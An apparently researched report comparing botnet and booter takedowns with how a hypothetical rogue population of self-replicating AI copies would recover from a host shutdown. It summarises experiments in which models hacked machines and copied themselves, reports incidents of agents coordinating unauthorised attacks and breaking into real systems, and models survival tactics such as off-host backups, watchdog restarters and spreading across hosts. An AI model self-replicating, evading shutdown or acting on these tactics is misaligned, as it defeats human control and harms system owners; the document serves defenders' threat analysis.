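Webstresser was the largest booter of its time, and police arrested its alleged administrators, but attacks fell only briefly worldwide. Reprisals against the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, partly masked the drop. Attacks there more than doubled for four weeks, while attacks on Germany stayed 29 percent below the expected level for nine weeks.

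Closing the market made many booters harder to find at the same time, although their servers and domain names still worked. A replacement forum opened a few months later but attracted only about 800 members before it closed in April 2018. After the seizure of a single booter, by contrast, customers could ask on a forum which one to use next. But Collier and colleagues found that a sudden influx of customers could overwhelm a small booter until its attacks stopped working properly.

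The 13 weeks may not all be due to the forum. Police had arrested the alleged operators of two well-known booters in the preceding seven weeks, and in early December 2016 an international operation against booter customers led to 34 arrests. The method also makes coincidental matches likely, because the researchers looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction and then matched them to events in the news. One such period, with attacks down 40 percent for eight weeks, matched the sentencing of the creators of Mirai, a botnet used for very large attacks. The researchers found no consistent effect from court cases, and noted that other events at the time may have disrupted the market.

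The December 2018 seizure closed two of the three leading booters. Unlike in 2022, the survivor benefited, ending up with about 60 percent of the market. Attacks did not start growing again until March, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), a study of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, also found only a temporary reduction. One booter in the study quickly resumed business under a new name.

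### Losing users without losing servers

Some of the strongest effects on users came from measures that left the service running. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that warned people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets had been rising throughout 2017. It stayed flat while the advertisements ran, even as attacks on American targets rose faster than before. Collier and colleagues concluded that the advertisements had mainly deterred new customers, and that new customers had been driving the growth. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended.

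Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from, lost its users for much longer. The United States sanctioned it in August 2022. According to *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), use fell by more than 90 percent within a month on all three networks studied. Use never recovered, even though the program kept working and the United States partly lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

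By contrast, the bulletproof hosts that governments sanctioned in 2025 show no sign of having lost their customers. One likely reason for the difference is that each user of a mixer hides among the others' deposits, so every departure makes the service worse for those who stay. A booter or a host works just as well with fewer customers, provided it can still cover its costs.

### The seizures of 2026

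Authorities acted against attack services at least three times in 2026. In March, the United States, Canada and Germany took action against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, such as routers and web cameras. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the warrants covered virtual servers as well as domain names, so this operation was broader than the booter seizures of 2022 and 2023.

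In April, an operation involving more than 20 countries seized over 50 domain names and led to four arrests. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* states that investigators also searched the servers behind some of the booters. Much of the effort targeted customers. Police had obtained details of more than three million user accounts from seized databases, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). Authorities also bought search advertisements and had more than 100 web addresses removed from search results.

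The September action shows that some booters keep or rebuild a large business after a seizure. On 15 September, the Justice Department seized the domain names of NightmareStresser. It had already seized another of the service's domain names in 2022, according to Greig's *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (2026). In April 2026, the site still called itself the longest-running platform of its kind. Customers had used it for hundreds of thousands of attacks or attempted attacks since 2022, according to the seizure warrant affidavit cited in Alaska Native News' *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (2026).

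None of these accounts gives figures for visits or attacks after the 2026 operations, so it is unknown how far either fell or how long recovery took. NightmareStresser could have returned under a new name within two days if it was as quick as the booters seized in 2022 and 2023, but the reports on its seizure came out too early to show whether it did.

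## How far does a rogue AI population resemble a botnet without its host?

A rogue AI population is a group of running copies of an AI system that maintain themselves and act without any owner's authorisation. There is no public evidence that one has ever existed. Botnets, booters and bulletproof hosts all had people behind them who could rent another server, but a rogue AI population might not. The main difference from a botnet would probably be what the host contained. McColo's shutdown left hundreds of thousands of bots running on other people's computers, while an AI population with all its copies at one host would have nothing left running to rebuild it.

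### Who has described the threat

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its "rogue replication threat model" in November 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the threat model as covering autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to the paper, self-replicating AI could get loose if a person released an AI worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, or if an AI system started copying itself on its own initiative. After a host shutdown, the person who released the worm could rebuild it, as Mega-D's operators rebuilt their botnet.

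AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies since then. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, come closest to comparing AI populations with botnets. They borrow from botnet research the distinction between a machine that someone has broken into and one that has joined the network. They also cite a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents could take over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets. But they study how a population grows, and no published analysis appears to use McColo or any other botnet takedown to predict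 how an AI population would recover. The comparison below is therefore an inference from separate evidence on botnets and on AI, and the AI evidence comes from laboratory tests.

### What models have done in tests

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, separately measured the skills a model needs to copy itself, such as obtaining resources and installing its weights (the learned numbers it needs to run) on a new machine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Air and colleagues also cite the institute's finding that success on self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

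A model that has the separate skills may not be able to combine them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) judged that loss of control would require several abilities working together over long periods in the real world, which systems at the time could not manage.

Air and colleagues then tested the whole process. A model had to break into a second machine, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the copy to answer questions. They ran the test on three generations of Claude and GPT models:

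| Model | Released | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

The column that excludes refusals is the better measure of ability, since a model copying itself on its own initiative would presumably not refuse. These models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The Qwen models did copy themselves; excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of runs and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33 percent.

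Some of the copies could make further copies. In one run, a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B in Canada led to successive copies in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. However, the targets were easy, with one simple flaw each and no defences. The researchers gave the model the target's address, but it had to find the flaw itself.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm for longer and on a more varied network. They seeded 33 isolated machines with common security flaws and ran the worm 15 times, for a week each time. On average, it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Guan and colleagues describe the first figure as 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. They seem to have divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm found.

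Both experiments needed at least one powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether cheap household devices would be enough. They think small models may be months away from spreading across such devices, and that the population might take days to double.

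The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the tests behind this forecast. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, spread to all eight machines in a simulated network of Android devices in four of five trials. The devices accepted connections without a login, and GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because it was too big for them. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed neither self-replication nor hacking. His criticism of this test is fair, but models did hack and self-replicate in the experiments by Air and Guan and their colleagues.

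*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. The review was published in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The 2026 experiments have made its rating out of date for an AI's ability to copy itself onto an undefended machine, but the rating still seems about right for a population that sustains itself against opposition.

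### Has it happened outside a laboratory?

Two incidents in 2026 had some features of a rogue AI population. Crawley and Tanaka describe how agents at OpenAI used an internal message board to share vulnerabilities and coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. They count this as a case of agents recruiting other AI systems that were already running. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models, which had been told that everything in their test environment was simulated, had broken into real systems after a misunderstanding left the environment connected to the internet. Neither account mentions copies of the AIs that kept running elsewhere.

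It is also unclear how often a model would try to replicate without instructions. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half of the models tested attempted it under operational pressure, but the UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. Robert Wiblin, discussing a METR report on the risk of unauthorised AI deployments inside AI companies, suggests that models might try because training rewards them for solving a problem by whatever means they can find, and more computing power often helps.

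### Controllers and copies

The table compares a botnet that has lost its host with an AI population in the same position.

| Part | Botnet after McColo | Rogue AI population | Effect on the interruption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the host holds | A few controllers | The copies themselves | Longer if most copies are there | Moderate |
| What survives elsewhere | Infected computers | Stored weights, perhaps some copies | Longer if only the weights survive | Moderate |
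| Who rebuilds | Human operators | Surviving copies or human helpers | Shorter if copies survive, possibly endless if there is nobody | Weak |
| What must be replaced | Ordinary servers | Accelerator chips for most of the lost copies | Longer | Fairly strong for 2026 models |
| What pays for it | Spam customers | Unknown income | Longer if the population pays rent | Very weak |

McColo's shutdown cut off Srizbi's controllers but left its bots intact. The copies in Air and colleagues' experiments had no controller, because each held the full weights and ran on its own machine. Shutting down a hosting provider would stop every copy there and leave the others working, so the population would shrink by that provider's share of the copies. Two of the four machines in the chain from Canada to India belonged to the same provider, so losing it would have halved the population. But the researchers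 chose the providers, so the experiment can't show how widely a real population would spread.

Other designs look more like a botnet. Many of the devices that Guan and colleagues' worm infected were too weak to run a model, so they sent their queries to infected machines with GPUs, which acted much like controllers. Guan and colleagues point out that removing any one machine would not stop the worm, because it puts another copy of the model on each GPU machine it takes over. But if those GPU machines were all at one host, shutting down that host would cut off the weaker devices, much as McColo's shutdown cut off Srizbi's bots. Zhou and Freeman's simulated network depended on a single server, so turning that server off would have stopped the copying.

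A rogue AI population that rents its machines could end up with many copies at one host, just as McColo hosted many of its customers' botnet controllers. If it runs on machines it has broken into, its copies are spread across many owners' networks, and shutting down one host would probably stop only a few. Stopping the rest would be more like cleaning up a botnet's infected computers. Police managed this with Emotet only after taking over its controllers.

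### Can the survivors rebuild?

The weights of an open-weight model would almost certainly survive a host's shutdown, because public websites offer them for download. In some of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the model fetched the weights from one of these sites instead of copying them from the first machine. A population built on a company's secret model would need a backup of the weights elsewhere.

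A brief reconnection might be long enough to copy a model. The large Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. Copying it would take 2.2 hours at the 15 megabytes a second that McColo reached during its 12-hour reconnection.

Stored weights alone, however, are a much weaker starting point than a set of infected computers. Srizbi's stranded bots could take orders as soon as they found a controller, but a model's weights do nothing until a running copy or a person loads them onto a suitable machine. The new copy would also lack anything the old ones had kept only at the host, such as their records and access to their accounts.

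A rogue AI population might survive the shutdown of its host if some copies were running elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a widely distributed AI worm might keep running after its original attacker or first server had gone, but that ordinary measures such as patching machines and isolating infected ones would still block its routes to new machines.

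People could also help a rogue AI population recover. Someone who had released a worm on purpose would still be free after a host shutdown and would have the same incentive as a botnet operator to start again. Other criminals might also find the copies useful and help restore them, much as Emotet returned through computers infected with TrickBot. If no copies survived and nobody helped, the interruption would last indefinitely.

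Few experiments show how AI copies behave when someone keeps shutting them down. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process periodically removes some of an agent's running services to free up resources. This is much milder than losing a host, because the agent still has the computers it needs to start new services.

### Could too few copies survive?

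Crawley and Tanaka's model raises the possibility that a population could survive a shutdown and still die out. In the model, all the copies work together on each attempt to add more:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

N is the number of copies, and dN/dt is its rate of change. Each attempt takes time τ and succeeds with probability p(N). A successful attempt adds κ new copies per existing copy, while a share μ of the existing copies is lost during each attempt. The population grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

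Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through branching possibilities. A larger group can search further and so is more likely to succeed, although each additional gain takes more work than the last. If the copies work well enough together, the population can have a critical size below which it shrinks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, so that the population needs a success rate above 20 percent to grow:

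- Before the shutdown, 1,000 copies succeed 40 percent of the time: 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.1 = +0.10, or 10 percent growth per attempt
- Afterwards, 200 copies succeed 15 percent of the time: 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.1 = −0.025, or a 2.5 percent decline per attempt

The shutdown removed only 80 percent of the 1,000 copies, but the remaining 200 would gradually disappear unless they found help or became more capable. If the copies worked independently, each one's chance of success would not depend on the group's size, so the 200 would grow at the same percentage rate as the original 1,000.

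Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory. It assumes that new hardware never runs short and that larger populations are no easier to detect than smaller ones. Nobody has measured the critical size for a real system. The theory is still a good reason not to assume that an AI population would recover just because some of it survived.

### Replacing the hardware

A botnet's controller could run on an ordinary server, and Srizbi's operators found replacement servers at a very small Estonian host. Each full copy of a current AI model needs scarcer equipment. In Air and colleagues' experiments, the large Qwen model ran on two high-end GPUs, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Qwen3.6-27B needed one older GPU, which cost $1 to $2 an hour.

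Only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers that a model could break into is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention.

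Hardware needs are the best-supported reason to expect a longer interruption, because researchers can measure them, but this reason could soon be out of date. In Air and colleagues' tests, a 27-billion-parameter model did better than one more than four times its size. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model set up an AI model to run on eight of nine types of hardware.

However, large models run slowly on cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes at 0.39 tokens a second. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 18 words a minute, slower than many people type. The copy would also probably stop if one of the boxes went offline, unless another could take over its part.

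### Paying for the copies

Srizbi's operators paid for a few dozen servers, and the owners of the 260,000 infected computers paid for the electricity the bots used. An AI population on rented machines would have to pay for all of its computing. At Air and colleagues' prices for the smaller model, running 1,000 copies on separate machines would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. Several agents can share one running model, which would reduce the bill but also put more of the population on each machine.

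A host shutdown would stop the lost copies from earning money just when the population needed it for new machines. Savings held elsewhere would help, as they presumably helped botnet operators. If the income came from customers, many of them might not return, as happened with the seized booters.

A rogue population running on stolen machines would pay no rent, and Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each new infection at zero. But the researchers supplied the machines in all these experiments, and no experiment required a model to earn enough to cover its running costs. It isn't known whether a rogue population could do so even before a shutdown.

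### Could AI copies react faster than people?

The best argument that the interruption would be short is that surviving copies could start rebuilding within minutes. Mega-D's human operators needed about three weeks to return after McColo went offline, and booter operators hit by a second seizure waited more than a day on average before even registering a new domain name. Air and colleagues report that each AI copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant.

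Faster reactions would shorten only part of a rogue AI population's recovery. Rustock had a new controller within days of McColo's shutdown, but it took about two months to infect enough computers to nearly regain its old size. Grum's operators had replacement servers within a day but still lost their botnet.

An AI population may take much longer to obtain suitable hardware, and the income to keep it running, than to make the copies. A population that already had spare machines and money could return very quickly. One that first had to earn the rent or find machines with suitable chips would gain little from making each copy in 30 minutes instead of a day.

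Defenders could also become faster. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch the vulnerabilities it would otherwise exploit, which would leave surviving copies of a rogue AI with fewer machines to take over.

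## How long would a host shutdown interrupt a rogue AI population?

A host shutdown could interrupt a rogue AI population for anything from a few hours to forever. If the copies ran at many hosts, the population would probably return to its old size within about four days. If every copy was at one host and only a backup survived elsewhere, a reasonable estimate for recovery is three weeks to three months. The interruption would be permanent if nothing survived and nobody wanted to restart the population.

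These ranges combine laboratory results, botnet measurements and some guesses. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still treats a full escape as hypothetical, so there is no real population to measure.

The estimates require calculating two periods. Rebuild time runs from the shutdown until one replacement copy works, and regrowth time runs from then until the population reaches its old size.

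### Getting one copy running

To rebuild, a surviving copy, a program or a person has to notice the loss, find a suitable machine, copy the weights to it and start the model. The copying is easy to calculate. For one terabyte of weights and a connection of one gigabit per second:

- One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits
- 8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours

The large Qwen model that Air and colleagues used is about an eighth of that size, so it would take 16 minutes.

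Starting a model on a new machine can be harder than moving it there. In those experiments, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B obtained the weights in all 27 runs in which it tried to replicate, but started the new copy in only 16. Across all runs, it succeeded about one time in three, so at 30 to 60 minutes per attempt it would typically need 1.5 to 3 hours. The larger model succeeded only 6 percent of the time on the third machine in a chain, so it would need about 16 attempts there, or 8 to 16 hours. These estimates assume that failures take as long as successes and that the model tries one machine at a time.

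An agent that uses a company's model over the internet can restart faster. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that such an agent has to copy only its own software and settings. But the company could stop every copy, wherever it was running, by closing the account.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the loss | 10 minutes | Never, if nothing is watching | Assumption |
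| Get a suitable machine | 10 minutes, with a funded account | 3 weeks | Assumption; Mega-D's return after McColo |
| Copy the weights | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours | Calculated above |
| Install and start | 30 minutes | 16 hours | Loosely based on Air and colleagues |
| Total | About an hour | About 3 weeks, or never | |

Copying takes 2.2 hours, which is less than half a percent of the three weeks in the slow case but most of the rebuild time when a machine is already available.

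The three-week figure is the least reliable in the table, because Mega-D's operators were looking for an ordinary server while also rewriting their software, and nobody has measured how long an AI would take to find a GPU it can rent or break into. The worm built by Guan and colleagues gives a hint, as its longest chains of copies averaged 5.1 generations in a week. If the spread continued all week, each generation took about 1.4 days, far longer than copying a model takes, even though the researchers had filled the network with security flaws.

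Human operators' recovery times are a useful comparison for the middle of the range. Vu and colleagues found that the seized booters that returned were back online after a median of 19 hours in the first wave of seizures and 42 hours in the second. However, these booters needed only a new domain name to return.

### Growing back

Suppose a shutdown removes a share *f* of the population and the rest grows at a steady rate *g* per day. After *t* days the population is (1 − *f*) × e^(*gt*) of its old size. Setting that equal to 1 gives the regrowth time:

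T = ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / *g*

McColo provides a check. Spam at Google fell by 70 percent, and Google put its growth in the first quarter of 2009 at 1.2 percent a day:

T = ln(1 / 0.30) / 0.012 = 1.204 / 0.012 = 100 days

The actual recovery took about 135 days, longer than the formula predicted. About two weeks of the difference came from the delay before spam began to rise, which the formula leaves out. Most of the rest came from growth slowing to about 0.45 percent a day as spam approached its old level. Growth averaged 0.9 percent a day over the 135 days.

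A rogue AI population's growth could slow in the same way if it was running out of machines to take over. For example, suppose it had filled 90 percent of the machines within its reach when a shutdown removed 70 percent of its copies. If growth slows in proportion to the machines already taken (the standard logistic curve), regrowth takes 2.65 times as long as the simple formula predicts.

The McColo check is also easier than a real forecast, because it uses a growth rate measured during the recovery, 1.2 percent a day. A forecaster in November 2008 would have had only earlier growth rates, and Google's figure for the third quarter of 2008 was 0.3 percent a day. At that rate, the recovery would have taken 401 days, three times as long as it actually took. Spam grew faster after the shutdown than before it, presumably because spammers still had customers and were replacing lost capacity. A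 population's growth before a shutdown may therefore be a poor guide to its growth afterwards.

### Why a botnet average would mislead

Solving the formula for the growth rate gives the rate implied by each measured recovery. The 3FN row uses Google's later statement that spam rebounded in less than a month, though Google's earlier figures cast doubt on it.

| Shutdown | Fall in total spam | Recovery time | Implied growth per day |
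|---|---|---|---|
| Atrivo | 10% | 3 days | 3.5% |
| McColo | 70% | 135 days | 0.9% |
| 3FN | 30% | Under a month | At least 1.2% |
| Real Host | 30% | 2 days | 18% |

The recovery rate after the Real Host shutdown was 20 times the rate after the McColo shutdown. Cutwail's bots only had to reconnect after Real Host, so that recovery wasn't really growth, whereas after McColo other botnets had to replace most of Srizbi's bots.

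Recovery after the Atrivo, McColo and Real Host shutdowns took 47 days on average, but none of the three recovery times was close to that figure. The average also counts spam from rivals, so it doesn't show how soon any one operation returned. It would be an even worse forecast for a rogue AI population, which would lose the AI copies themselves and need scarcer hardware to replace them.

### How fast could an AI population grow?

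The only published growth estimate for small AI replicators, the "doubling time of days" given by Zhou and Freeman, is vague. If it means two to seven days, the growth rate is:

- Doubling in 2 days: ln(2) / 2 = 0.35 per day
- Doubling in 7 days: ln(2) / 7 = 0.10 per day

This forecast concerns models that can't yet self-replicate reliably. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole process. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), also reported "significant challenges". Zhou and Freeman expected that if small models kept improving at their past rate, then by the end of 2026 they would match the larger models that had completed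 a simplified version of the test.

Guan and colleagues' worm grew slightly faster. It started on one machine and had made an average of 20.4 copies after seven days, which implies a growth rate of ln(21.4) / 7 = 0.44 per day and a doubling time of 1.6 days. It probably spread faster at first, because a network of 33 machines soon runs out of targets. But 1.6 days is probably too short a doubling time for full copies on the open internet, because the network had no defenders and many of the infected machines depended on others to run the model.

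Estimates based on copying speed alone are unrealistic. If every copy made another each hour and always found a machine, one copy would become 16.8 million (2^24) within a day. In Air and colleagues' chain experiment, each copy attacked only the next machine in line, so the experiment did not test this kind of growth.

The table gives regrowth times at these rates. The last column uses the rate at which spam grew after McColo.

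| Share removed | Doublings needed | Doubling in 1.6 days | In 2 days | In 7 days | In 58 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.6 days | 2 days | 7 days | 58 days |
| 70% | 1.7 | 2.8 days | 3.5 days | 12 days | 100 days |
| 90% | 3.3 | 5.3 days | 6.6 days | 23 days | 192 days |
| 99% | 6.6 | 11 days | 13 days | 47 days | 384 days |

Removing 99 percent of the copies instead of 90 percent leaves a tenth as many survivors but only doubles the regrowth time. Halving the growth rate also doubles it.

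### Three scenarios

All three scenarios start with 1,000 copies and use doubling times of two to seven days. They assume that the host stays closed and that enough copies survive for the population to keep growing. If too few survive, which is possible in Crawley and Tanaka's model, the population never recovers.

In the first scenario, every copy and every backup is at one host. The shutdown removes everything, so *f* is 1 and the formula gives no finite answer. A person could start again if the copies were of an open-weight model. Getting the first copy running would probably take between 19 hours (the booters' median) and three weeks. Growing from one copy to 1,000 would then take ten doublings, or 20 to 70 days. The new population would also lack its predecessor's records and accounts, so it is debatable whether the same population had recovered.

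The second scenario is the same except that a backup survives elsewhere, along with something that can restart it, such as a small program on a cheap server that checks whether the copies still respond. The first copy could be running again in anywhere from an hour to three weeks. Regrowth would still take 20 to 70 days, for a total of 20 to 91 days. If the backup restarted ten copies at once, regrowth would take 13 to 47 days. A population with enough savings, and accounts that let it rent 1,000 GPUs at once, could skip regrowth and be back within a day or so.

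In the third scenario, the copies are spread over many hosts, and the host that was shut down held 10 to 30 percent of them. The other copies keep running, so the population never stops operating entirely. Replacing the lost copies takes between 7 hours, for a 10 percent loss at the fastest rate, and 3.6 days, for a 30 percent loss at the slowest.

| Scenario | Depth | First replacement copy | Back to 1,000 copies |
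|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at one host, nobody restarts it | 100% | Never | Never |
| Everything at one host, a person restarts it | 100% | 19 hours to 3 weeks | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Copies at one host, backup elsewhere | 100% | 1 hour to 3 weeks | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Copies at many hosts | 10–30% | Other copies never stop | 7 hours to 4 days |

These ranges are based on assumed values and are not confidence intervals, and the true values could easily lie outside them. At the rate spam grew after McColo, the many-host population would need 9 to 30 days to recover, and growing from one copy to 1,000 would take a year and a half.

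The outcome depends most on whether anything that can make new copies survives outside the host. If something does, the population can recover; if not, the loss is permanent. Defenders may not know which is the case when they act. The growth rate matters next, changing the length of the interruption in the second scenario by 50 days. The time needed to find a machine changes it by up to three weeks, and the time needed to copy the weights changes it by about two hours.

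All of this could go out of date quickly. METR expected the robustness of rogue deployments "to increase substantially in the coming months", as quoted by Vermes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*.

### Shutting down one host after another

Defenders could also repeat the shutdown each time the population returned. If the population is offline for D days and then runs for U days before the next shutdown, it is offline for D / (D + U) of the time. For example, two days offline after every 30 days running is 2 / 32, or about 6 percent.

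| Down each time | Up in between | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 19 hours | 141 days (the gap between the two booter waves) | 0.6% |
| 2 days | 30 days | 6% |
| 2 days | 10 days | 17% |
| 2 days | 2 days | 50% |
| 20 days | 30 days | 40% |

To keep a rogue AI population offline more than half the time, defenders have to shut it down again before it has been up for as long as it was down. If each outage lasts two days, they would need to shut down each new host within two days of the population's return, or more than once every four days. Known campaigns have been much slower. Researchers had worked on McColo for up to two years, and the two waves of booter seizures were almost five months apart. If defenders need ten days to find each new host, each outage has to last more than ten days to keep the population offline most of the time.

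Those figures treat the population as either up or down. If each shutdown removes only some of the copies, the population shrinks over time when shutdowns come faster than it can regrow. The regrowth table therefore also gives the longest interval between shutdowns that would keep the population from growing. For a population that doubles every seven days, that interval is 12 days if each shutdown removes 70 percent of the copies, or 3.6 days if each removes 30 percent. For one that doubles every two days, the intervals are 3.5 days and about one day.

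*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives a similar condition for continuous takedowns: an AI can persist if it starts new copies faster than defenders remove old ones. The time defenders take to detect an intruder is better compared with the population's full doubling time than with the time needed to make a copy, because doubling also includes finding machines to run on. Copying alone is so much faster than detection that comparing those two makes the defenders' position look hopeless.

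Suppose that defenders remove each copy as soon as its machine's owner detects it, and that detection takes a median of ten days, the figure that Air and colleagues use for companies:

- Removal rate: ln(2) / 10 = 0.07 per day
- Slow population: 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03 per day, so it doubles every 23 days instead of every 7
- Fast population: 0.35 − 0.07 = 0.28 per day, so it doubles every 2.5 days instead of every 2

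Ordinary detection would therefore greatly slow the first population and hardly affect the second. If the median detection time fell from ten days to seven, the first population would stop growing. But the ten-day figure is for companies, and the owner of an infected television box might never notice the infection.

### What is a short interruption worth?

A shutdown may prevent very little activity. If the population would otherwise have stayed the same size, the shutdown prevents T − *f* / *g* days of normal activity. For McColo, this is 100 − 58 = 42 days, the same as the lower estimate from Google's data points. For the AI population spread over many hosts, it is between about 20 minutes and 14 hours.

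A population that was still growing loses more, because it reaches every later size T days later than it otherwise would have. For example, removing 70 percent of a population that doubles every week delays it by 12 days. The delay is permanent unless the population later grows faster or reaches a limit that it would have reached anyway.

How defenders use the delay probably matters more than the delay itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists separating parts of a network and cancelling stolen passwords among the measures that still stop an AI worm from spreading. An organisation can cancel passwords and disconnect infected machines within hours, but patching everything takes longer. Guan and colleagues note that a patch for the flaw exploited by WannaCry, a worm that spread worldwide in 2017, had existed for months before the attack. Their own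 worm read public security advisories and exploited flaws disclosed after its model's training ended, so leaving a newly announced flaw unpatched for several weeks would be risky.

If these measures halved the growth rate, regrowth from a single copy would take 40 to 140 days instead of 20 to 70, and would also take twice as long after every later shutdown. Two days of downtime could help defenders a lot if they used the time to take these measures, but very little if they only waited for the population to return.

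If defenders seized the servers, the disks might show where the other copies and backups are, which accounts pay for them, and which machines the population had already broken into. Defenders could then shut down several hosts on the same day. A population that doubles weekly would take 23 days to regrow after losing 90 percent of its copies, compared with under 4 days after losing 30 percent.
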